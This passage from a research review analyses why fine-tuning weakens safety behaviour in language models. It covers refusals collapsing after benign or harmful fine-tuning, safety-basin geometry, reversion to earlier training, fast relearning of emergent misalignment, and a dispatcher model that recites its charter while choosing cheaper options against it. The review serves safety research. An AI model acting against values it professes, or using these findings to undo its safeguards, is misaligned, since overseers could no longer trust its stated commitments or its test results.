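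The paper also emphasizes how few tokens it took to override 190 million. It puts the 164 examples at 45,000 tokens in the caption of its opening figure, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. Examples ran from 300 to 1,200 tokens, so the total should be between about 49,000 and 197,000, and the lowest figure is probably wrong. The number of examples is a safer measure. Tokens from a memo about dispatchers and from a demonstrated assignment are hardly comparable anyway, because only the demonstration trains the model directly on the decision being tested.

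The 2% figure also makes the contrary evidence look weaker than it was. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they can't distinguish between them. All 164 examples that can distinguish between them favor profit. Consider a learner that initially assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 that dispatchers follow the charter, and that expects either kind of dispatcher to act against its motive in one case out of 100. Each contrary example would divide those odds by 99, so after two the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favor of profit. If midtraining worked as a prior, deciding only what the data left open, 164 contrary examples should override it.

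Midtraining does not appear to have put the models in a basin that resists contrary evidence. If it had, the midtrained models should have moved less than the control when trained on the same contrary examples, and neither did. When the examples favored profit, the odds of making the charter's choice over the cheapest one fell about 80-fold in the charter-midtrained model and about 12-fold in the control. When the examples favored the charter, the odds of choosing the cheapest crew fell about 15-fold in the profit-midtrained model and 13-fold in the control. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded percentages and one training run per condition, but none suggests resistance. The training that changed the models' choices was also short, a LoRA run of 512 steps. The team did not measure loss barriers, so the midtrained models could still have been in different basins, but any such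 basins did not keep the motive from changing.

The idea of a prior also leaves some results unexplained. A fixed prior should leave the midtrained model with the same relative advantage over the control after both see the same evidence. In GLM, the profit motive roughly kept its advantage, but the charter motive lost most of its own. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, little remained of either advantage. Its charter-midtrained version followed the charter in 5% of conflict cases after the contrary examples, compared with 10% for the control.

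Another experiment, in which 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit, and 80% were ambiguous, suggests why. Most of midtraining's effect disappeared, so midtraining does not break every tie. Unlike the ambiguous examples, the evenly divided ones included direct conflicts between the charter and profit, which the model could fit by making each choice about half the time. Midtraining seems to matter most for kinds of cases that the later data leaves out entirely.

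The amount of contrary data needed to undo the effect of earlier training varies between models. In their work on model spec midtraining, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on examples of good conduct and replaced some with examples of the opposite. In Qwen2.5, replacing 2% raised the rate of harmful actions in a test of AI agents from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. The midtrained model stayed safer, but its rate rose at least as much. With 20% contrary examples, its rate reached 67%, matching that of the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3 did not return to its original rate until 80% of the examples were contrary.

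After fine-tuning that included the 2% of contrary examples, the charter-midtrained model weighed cost against the charter's rules rather than switching entirely from one motive to the other. In the conflict cases, the charter's choice cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, the model kept following the charter even as the researchers raised that premium. With the contrary examples included, it followed the charter less often as the premium rose.

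None of this was apparent from talking to the model. The model trained on contrary examples could still recite and endorse the charter, and it scored about as well on a quiz about the charter as the version trained without those examples. The two versions also applied the charter's rules about equally often to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, and favored a fairness policy over a cheaper supplier at similar rates. In tests on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, a prompt that named the charter and reminded the model to follow it did not noticeably change the model's assignments. Only a prompt containing the charter's full text did.

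## How far fine-tuning can go before safety behavior fails

The dispatcher models stopped following the charter after training on examples that contradicted it. Refusals can also weaken after fine-tuning on data unrelated to harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *EvoLM*) showed this early on in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass through ordinary instruction datasets, then sent each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5.

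| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

A higher learning rate or a smaller batch generally made the damage worse, but more passes through Alpaca did not always. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 did not lower it further. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning does far more damage with far less data.

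The problem persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, full fine-tuning on only 100 school mathematics problems raised a small Qwen3 model's average harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on the same kind of 5-point scale. The same problems raised a Llama 3.2 model's score from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning, but with LoRA its score was 1.10. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama LoRA run and one other left the score slightly below its starting value. A developer would therefore want to know in advance how much fine-tuning a particular model can undergo before its safety behavior fails.

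### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how changing a safety-trained model's weights affects its safety. They randomly changed the weights of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sent each altered model 80 harmful requests. They scaled the change to each layer, so a setting of 0.5 changes a layer by half the length of its weight vector.

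Small changes left the models about as safe as before. Once the changes passed a certain size, which differed between models, safety collapsed almost all at once. The models still wrote fluently after the collapse, so they had not simply stopped working. Peng and colleagues call the region before the drop a safety basin.

Their measure of it, VISAGE, uses S(α), the percentage of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse after a change of size α:

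VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

The score is averaged over three random directions and combines the basin's width with its depth. For example, a model that refuses everything for α between −0.2 and 0.2, and nothing elsewhere, scores 40. So does a model that refuses half of all requests between −0.4 and 0.4, and nothing elsewhere. The published formula also averages only cases where S is below 100. Taken literally, this would drop the fully unsafe models and lose most of the information about width.

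Llama 3 8B had the highest score, followed by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each model complied with at most 2.5% of a larger set of 520 harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test barely separated them. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher scores were also safer after fine-tuning, so the score may reflect a weakness that the refusal test does not detect. But the four models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. These fine-tuning tests also used harmful data, so the ranking might not hold for benign fine-tuning.

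### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested more abilities and more kinds of direction. (They are not the Chen and colleagues of *Retaining by Doing*.) They added independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal did not change up to a σ of 0.001, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge held up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The paper mistakenly attributes GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 5.5% to 31.8% to Llama 2.

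They describe these regions as nested basins, with pretraining creating a broad one for basic language ability and later stages creating narrower ones near it for safety, mathematics and coding. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the safety basin was about as wide as the basic one, but in Mistral it was much narrower, so they expect Mistral to lose safety more easily. They inferred which stage created each basin, because the large models they tested were all fully trained assistants.

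The sharp edges come partly from the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted each answer as right or wrong, and when they used likelihoods instead, the landscape became smooth. A model that always picks its most likely response can go from 99% to 51% confidence in a refusal without any change in its score. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the edges, because noise changed the wording of Qwen's refusals while the model kept refusing.

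Next they searched for the most damaging direction, keeping the change the same size as the random ones. Every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Moving along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version affected safety much as moving in a random direction did. The safe region was narrower in the direction produced by fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca.

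Chen and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning stays within the basin and preserves earlier abilities. But they call fine-tuning benign only when its data is similar to the model's original training data, and they put Alpaca in a separate category, so their conclusion doesn't cover the case that Qi and colleagues documented.

They also measured how far various kinds of training move the weights. All distances in the table are from the Qwen2.5-7B assistant.

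| Change to the model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Back to the base model, before assistant training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues say that these models remain inside the basin because their fine-tuning distances are all below 251. By that measure, the base model is inside it too, even though they excluded base models from their tests because those models cannot hold a conversation. A move about a tenth as long as the noise can undo all of the assistant training, which would matter if later fine-tuning tends to push a model back toward its pretrained state. The harmful run moved the weights less than a thousandth as far as the noise, and safety collapsed quickly along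 that direction. So the distance a model can withstand in random directions is not a safe distance for fine-tuning.

### A guarantee for very small moves

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction. It applies to a noise-averaged model, meaning one that gets fresh random noise in its weights before it is used. Let p be its average safety score before fine-tuning, and ‖Δθ‖ the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Afterward, the average score is at least

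Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

This works because the noisy models form a cloud centered on the original weights, and fine-tuning moves the center. If the center moves by much less than σ, the old and new clouds contain mostly the same models, so their average scores must be similar. In the worst case, all the unsafe models lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. If 10% of the original cloud is beyond this boundary, the boundary is 1.28σ from the center, so moving the center by 1.28σ puts half the cloud on the unsafe side.

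For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found that p was at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The guarantee then shrinks as follows.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Even the gentler Alpaca run moved the weights by 0.25, about 65 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning goes beyond the guaranteed region. The model may still be safe there, but the bound is too weak to be useful.

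In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, random noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or 260, which is roughly 68,000 times the 50% distance. It is this long because it spreads over billions of directions, moving the model by only about σ in any one of them. If safety depended on 100 directions, this noise would move the model by only about 0.03 within them, but a fine-tuning update could lie entirely in those directions. A basin that is wide in random directions therefore gives almost no assurance that safety will survive an update with a consistent direction.

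A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee, but guaranteeing a 50% score after the larger Alpaca run would take a σ of about 2.5, around 400 times the noise level that reduced Qwen's coding score to zero.

Widening the basin might still help in practice. The researchers pretrained one small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights at every step and another normally, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. Loss on the original web text rose by 0.40 for the model trained with noise and by 0.55 for the other, and both learned Alpaca about as quickly. This resembles the benefit of sharpness-aware training, but the experiment measured forgetting of web text, not refusals.

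Chen and colleagues also propose that well-intentioned fine-tuning should damage a model no more than random noise does, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their results contradict this when the two are compared at the same distance from the original model. In a normally pretrained GPT-2, the strongest noise raised the loss from 3.05 to 7.41, while fine-tuning on another collection of web text raised it to 8.53 at a hundredth of that distance. Resistance to noise also did not always predict resistance to fine-tuning. One model trained with a form of dropout had a lower loss than the normal model under noise (4.97) but a higher loss after the same fine-tuning (10.42).

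### How curvature can bend an update toward safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can move a model's weights along the directions that safety depends on, even if those directions are relatively few and the update starts out perpendicular to all of them. The paper attributes this to the gradient changing as the weights move.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can leave safety intact at first and then damage it. Both weights start at zero, and moving w1 away from zero raises the safety loss by 50w1², while w2 has no effect on safety. Near the start, the fine-tuning loss is w1·w2 − w2. Its gradient is (w2, w1 − 1), which is (0, −1) at the starting point, so the first step changes only w2 and does not affect safety. But once w2 is positive, the gradient for w1 is also positive, so training starts to push w1 below zero and the safety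 loss rises.

With very small steps, after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), w2 is about t and w1 is about −t²/2. The safety loss is therefore about 12.5t⁴. It is 0.001 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.33 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 16, which can make a slow, steady process look like a sudden failure.

The paper proves a general version of this under three conditions:

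- Safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions.
- The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions, at most a small amount ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward them with at least some strength γ.

Movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sharply safety responds to it, is then at least γt²/2 − εt, apart from higher-order terms. If ε is negligible, the rise in safety loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8. In the example, γ is 10, so this bound is the same 12.5t⁴.

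The proof also assumes that the model's safety behavior is perfect before fine-tuning, meaning that its probabilities on safety-relevant prompts exactly match the ideal ones. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but its result requires smooth losses and infinitesimal training steps, and holds only for an early period. "Safety loss" here refers to the probability of ideal responses, which can fall for some time before a model stops refusing.

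The paper calls the degradation "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if the third condition holds, and that condition already assumes that training bends toward the sensitive directions. On a task with γ = 0, the theorem would predict no damage. The main question is therefore how large γ is in real fine-tuning. The paper does not answer it because the calculation requires too much compute for language models.

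Its experiments test other parts of the theory. In them, the Fisher information for safe responses is concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. Some of this concentration may be an artifact, because an estimate from 100 responses with one gradient each can have at most 100 nonzero directions, no matter how large the model is.

The researchers also compute an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is a compressed version of the change in weights and F is the Fisher information before fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage. An exception was 100 Alpaca examples selected as likely to harm safety. These raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random ones, but their overlap score did not clearly stand out. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harm.

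The overlap score is evidence that damaging updates tend to end up in sensitive directions. But it uses the total change in weights after training, so it cannot distinguish an update that curved toward those directions from one that pointed at them from the first step. If the path curves, a defense that only removes the harmful part of the first update is not enough.

### Spillover from overlapping gradients

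Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* without relying on curvature. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning data and prove a lower limit on it.

Suppose the earlier linear model, which predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, predicts 1 for the input (1, 1), and fine-tuning raises this to 2. Gradient descent adds 0.5 to each weight. The prediction for (1, 0) then also rises by 0.5, although that input was not in the training data, while the prediction for (1, −1) stays the same. The prediction for a new input changes only if its gradient overlaps with the training example's gradient.

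For larger models, the theorem considers every direction that can be built from the gradients of the fine-tuning examples, which together form their tangent space. A step of length 1 in any of these directions changes the outputs on other inputs by some average squared amount. Let ω² be the smallest such amount. Spillover is then at least

c · (ω·r / s)²

where r is the size of the change that fine-tuning must make on its own examples, s is the most that a step of length 1 can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. In the example, with (1, 0) as the only other input, ω² = 0.5, r = 1 and s = √2, so (ω·r/s)² is 0.25, exactly the squared change in the prediction for (1, 0).

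Keeping the weights close to their starting point does not prevent this spillover, because gradient descent in the example already finds the shortest update that fits the data. Adding 1 to w2 alone is a longer update (1 instead of 0.71), but it also gives the right prediction for (1, 1) and leaves the prediction for (1, 0) unchanged. So plain gradient descent always causes spillover under the theorem's conditions, but some other methods of fitting the same data can avoid it.

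The proof applies only to squared error with few examples and a perfect fit, in a "lazy" regime where the weights move so little that the gradients barely change. This is nearly the opposite of the curvature argument, in which changing gradients cause the damage. The theorem's bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because ω² then depends on the least harmful of a larger set of directions. Spillover includes every change in output, even harmless or beneficial ones, so the theorem does not predict a fall in refusals.

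Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks with artificial data. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, then changed the answers for a few inputs from one population and fine-tuned the model on them. Outputs for the other population changed more when the two populations shared more directions. Penalizing changes to the weights made them move less, but outputs for the other population still changed considerably when the two shared many directions.

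In another test, spillover grew as the second population became more spread out, and the researchers conclude that distance between inputs doesn't protect a model. This evidence is weaker, because the more distant inputs were also larger, and in a linear model larger inputs magnify any change in the weights. The researchers did not test language models and say larger experiments are needed to confirm that the explanation applies to them.

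### Whether this is the same kind of basin

The safety basin differs from the basin in work on linear mode connectivity, which concerns the line between two trained models. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues start from one model and measure how much its weights can be randomly changed before its pass-or-fail scores drop. Random changes almost never point along the line to a fine-tuned model, so neither test can replace the other.

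A model also does not have to cross a barrier to leave a safety basin. Along the line from the weights of Llama 2's chat model to those of its base model, Peng and colleagues found that safety stayed level at first but was much worse at the base model. The models in between do not have to be less safe than the base model.

Once a model has been fine-tuned, the idea of a basin adds little to knowing how far and in which direction the weights moved. A developer can measure where refusals fail along the line between the old and new weights, which the basin's width in random directions does not show. The idea would be more useful if the width, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how much safety a later stage would remove. The ranking of four models is weak evidence that it does, and the GPT-2 results are mixed.

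The web-text and safety-text branches that Lu and colleagues trained would allow a better test. They refused about equally often before DPO, and DPO apparently moved them equally far, yet the safety-text branch kept more of its refusals. If that branch could also withstand more random noise before DPO, measuring basin width would have distinguished the branches when testing refusals did not. If both could withstand the same amount, the difference in refusals after DPO would have to come from the direction in which DPO moved them.

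## Reversion toward earlier training and faster relearning

Several papers argue that later fine-tuning often pushes a model back toward its state after earlier training, which would help explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. They disagree about the cause, and so about which stage has the strongest influence on a model.

### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns toward its pretrained behavior when training is reversed.

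Their explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model can encode a token to which it gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with p = 1/8 costs 3 bits. Lowering the usual training loss therefore also shortens the code. If one model has to compress two datasets together, its best probabilities are averages weighted by size:

p(combined) = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

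Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the datasets, and p₁ and p₂ are how often a given continuation appears in each. The larger dataset dominates the average.

Ji and colleagues' main theorem applies to a model trained on a large pretraining set, an alignment set that is k times smaller, and a small third dataset. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. The same force stretches the softer spring, which represents the alignment data, further.

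The proof assumes that all tokens are binary, that the datasets are independent, and that frequencies within each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the last assumption as their theory's main limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem's model trains on all three datasets at once rather than in stages.

Suppose harmful requests are refused 10% of the time in pretraining data and 100% of the time in alignment data, and that pretraining data contains 1,000 times as many of these requests. The combined formula gives a refusal rate of 10.1%. Yet a short round of safety training can make a real model refuse nearly every such request, because the model trains on the safety data last and separately from the pretraining data. Since the theory wrongly predicts that alignment barely works, it is a poor guide to how alignment wears off.

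The paper also uses its "normalized" compression rate inconsistently. It defines this rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it interprets a higher value as worse. Under that definition, the theorem implies that adding the third dataset improves the model's fit to the alignment data.

### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested resistance in experiments that don't depend on the theorem. They split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned Llama models on each part in turn, and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones. Training loss was lower for later checkpoints trained on earlier ones' answers in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, it was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint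 to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second. The smallest gap was 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721).

This is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining. The later checkpoint had trained on everything the earlier one had, so it may simply have retained the ability to write such answers. The earlier checkpoint's answers may also have been more predictable, which would lower the loss for any model that trained on them.

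To test rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were either positive and negative film reviews or safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and dropped below the others' after enough negative training. The decline then slowed. The pattern was similar when negative reviews came first, and when the second stage used DPO.

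The fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model. This resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in heavily pretrained models, and a declining learning rate may be a confound here too.

Training on the negative data directly instills the opposite behavior, which explains much of the fall without any reversion toward earlier training. Reversion toward a common point also wouldn't explain why the models with the most positive training end up lowest, because it could bring them down to the level of the others but not below it.

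*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are far from the target, cause more reversion than others.

### Forces from the new data and from the model's own outputs

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how each training step changes a model's alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. "Aligned" can mean safe, positive in tone or anything else a judge can check.

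In the simplest case, the answer is a single token and raising one token's logit has no effect on the others. Let π⁺ be the probability of an aligned token and π⁻ the probability of an unaligned one. Let π̃⁺ be the distribution over aligned tokens, given that the answer is aligned, and π̃⁻ the equivalent for unaligned tokens. The new data has distribution p. One small step of SFT with learning rate η then changes the score by about

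ΔS = η π⁺π⁻ [ (π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)·p − π⁺Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻Σ(π̃⁻)² ]

The first term in the square brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the new data resemble the model's own aligned answers more than its unaligned ones. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current outputs.

Suppose π⁺ is 0.9 and the unaligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, so Σ(π̃⁻)² = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

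| Aligned answers | Σ(π̃⁺)² | Rebound force |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 1 | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 |
| Spread evenly over ten tokens | 0.1 | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 |

The rebound force is about 11 times as strong for a model that always refuses in the same words as for one that varies its wording, because SFT lowers each token's logit in proportion to its current probability, then raises the logits of tokens in the new data. A single refusal token with probability 0.9 has its logit lowered by 0.9η. If ten refusal tokens each have probability 0.09, their logits fall by only 0.09η each, so they keep more of their lead over the unaligned tokens.

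Despite its name, the rebound force has no term that represents pretraining. It would push π⁺ down to 9% in the one-token example and to 50% in the ten-token example, whatever the pretrained model did. It also has no net effect if the new data match the model's own outputs, because the driving force then cancels it exactly. This fits the finding that models forget less when they train on answers they have just generated.

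The general version covers multi-token answers and adds weights for how much training in one context changes the logits in another. Huang and colleagues assume that these weights stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. They can't measure the two forces directly in a large model, so their experiments test only whether the model's behavior fits the theory.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B base models were first trained to follow instructions, then fine-tuned on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, regardless of how long the safe stage had lasted. This is simpler than the rebound Ji and colleagues described, in which longer alignment training led to a faster fall.

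The test of narrowness used four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. One repeated a single refusal sentence, another used ten refusal sentences, a third used a Qwen model's own safe answers, and the last rewrote those answers in ten styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer. Among equally safe models, those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during both unsafe training and training on Alpaca.

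The Alpaca test was meant to isolate the rebound force, on the assumption that ordinary instructions exert little driving force on safety. But Alpaca consists of compliant answers, which may resemble compliance with harmful requests. The sets also differed in length and content as well as variety, so explanations in the longer answers could have made them more durable.

### Faster relearning of faded behavior

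The theory also predicts that a behavior can fade from a model's scores and still be easier to teach again. Suppose two models each give an aligned answer 10% of the time and spread their unaligned answers over ten tokens. One has never had alignment training, and its aligned answers are also spread over ten tokens. The other was aligned and then lost its alignment, and its remaining aligned answers all use the token that the alignment data taught.

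| Model | Driving force from the alignment data | Rebound force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never aligned | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Aligned, then reversed | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The same alignment data initially raises the second model's score more than five times as fast, even though the two models had equal scores.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a third stage that repeated the first. It started from the second-stage checkpoint whose score was closest to the model's original score. For safety and sentiment, the two scores had to be within half a percentage point. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behavior, which they call the rehearsal priming effect.

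Unwanted traits also returned faster. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. A few steps of training on good advice largely removed the misbehavior, but a few more steps on the harmful advice could bring it back, and it returned faster in models that had originally trained on that advice for longer. The evidence is noisier than for safety because the misalignment test has only 44 prompts and the scores had to match only within three points.

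The matched checkpoints' probabilities also showed traces of the first stage. The table gives the geometric mean probability that Gemma assigned to each token of the first-stage data once its behavior had returned to the original level. The means cover three runs, and the zero column shows the original model.

| First-stage data | 0 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
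| Safe answers | 25.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| Harmful advice | 9.8% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Positive film reviews | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The jump from the first column to the second overstates what the model retained from the first stage, because the original model also lacked the second stage, and training on negative film reviews would probably make positive ones more predictable too. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence of retention. That rise is clear for safe answers, small for film reviews and inconsistent for harmful advice.

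The result means that a model may pass a behavioral test after corrective training and still need very little data to misbehave again. A model that has lost its refusals may also need less retraining to restore them than a developer would expect from its scores.

### A direction back toward earlier training

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) looks for reversion in a model's internal activity. It hypothesizes that large early training stages establish a dominant pattern of behavior, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. Researchers can't observe the dominant pattern directly, so the paper substitutes a reference point from the model's training history. The reversion direction points from the aligned model toward that reference.

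The paper compared this direction with the change in activity during fine-tuning on harmless data. Their cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the 20th, which means that about 18% and then 42% of the change's squared magnitude lay along the direction. A single direction thus captures much of the early change, but less than half.

All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This test is easy to pass because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A harder test would compare the measurements with those for other directions in which the model's activity often varies.

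Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction. The harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss on the new task. But the intervention also changed the cosine similarity after 100 steps from 0.65 to −0.21. Only stopping movement in that direction would bring it to about zero, so the intervention seems to have made the model drift the opposite way, which could explain some of the fall in harmfulness. The paper also doesn't claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety.

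*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* casts doubt on the idea that safety has its own separable directions. Blocking a direction that general learning also uses might therefore reduce performance on other tasks more than it did in this experiment.

### Refusals overridden near the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, the source of the earlier result that ten safety examples could restore refusals, proposes that a model still recognizes harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. On this account, pretraining teaches the model to represent harmful content, safety training connects those representations to refusals, and later fine-tuning disrupts that connection, mostly in the last few layers.

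The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as released, and after further safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The extra safety training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 6% to zero for Llama and from 7% to zero for Qwen. Each version was then fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, with these results.

| Model and ordinary data | As released | 256 safety examples | About 10,000 safety examples |
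|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

These figures only partly support the claim that deeper alignment rebounds more strongly. A little extra safety training left every model less safe after fine-tuning than no extra training did, as the claim predicts. But 10,000 extra safety examples always left the model safer than 256 did.

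The training was harsh enough that, with all weights trainable, the 100 Alpaca examples also reduced the released Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the MMLU score barely changed and only 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded, fewer than before fine-tuning. LoRA protected less well with 5,000 examples, after which 44.8% of harmful requests succeeded.

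To find where refusals fail, the researchers converted each layer's activity into token scores. In the fine-tuned Llama model, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This is reasonable evidence that the model still partly recognized harmful requests.

They then copied activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activity restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, but it was almost certain to copy the preference too, because the final scores are computed directly from that activity. Copying from earlier layers had less effect. This result is more informative because it suggests that the late layers were processing the same information differently.

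The paper's measurements of curvature are also ambiguous. After fine-tuning, the largest curvature of the refusal loss in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. The researchers estimate curvature from squared gradients, which grow when a model gives refusals less probability. The higher curvature could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

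Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the success rate from 85.7% to 34.8% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The paper takes this as evidence that safety knowledge survives, but an apology makes a refusal the natural continuation even for a model with little sense of which requests are harmful. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence, since the same words worked much better after more safety training.

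### Whether the largest, earliest or latest stage dominates

Two earlier experiments contradict elasticity's prediction that the largest dataset dominates, whatever the order. In both, changing the order of training changed the result even though the total data stayed the same. Lu and colleagues found that safety text protected refusals when it came after an equal amount of web text, but not when it came before. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* found that moving some music text from the second stage into pretraining helped models keep their musical ability through a third stage.

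The dispatcher experiment also counts against elasticity, because a few contrary examples in the last stage outweighed much of the effect of a far larger midtraining stage. One test also found no elastic rebound in models that had been through alignment pretraining. The size of a stage does matter somewhat, however, since the protection that Lu and colleagues measured shrank as the amount of earlier pretraining grew.

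The gravitational account predicts that a large early stage dominates. This is hard to test on ordinary language models because pretraining is both the earliest stage and by far the largest. Lu and colleagues reversed the order in their experiment, but this doesn't settle the question because both windows were tiny compared with the pretraining before them. A better test would train a model on a small stage, then on a much larger one that teaches something different, and measure which stage's behavior returns after further fine-tuning.

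In Huang and colleagues' account, the latest data drive changes in the model, and earlier stages matter through the outputs and internal connections they leave behind. On the refusal-routing account, the latest stage similarly controls behavior, while knowledge from earlier stages survives. Both accounts can explain why a few examples are enough to reverse a behavior and a few more to restore it. It is harder for them to explain why music data early in training improved retention without improving the model's immediate performance on music, though lasting differences in internal connections could account for it.

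Sheikh's experiments on worked solutions partly support the idea that skills learned from narrow outputs are fragile. Training on repeated solutions made a skill easy to disrupt, but training on only the most typical solutions, without repetition, did not.

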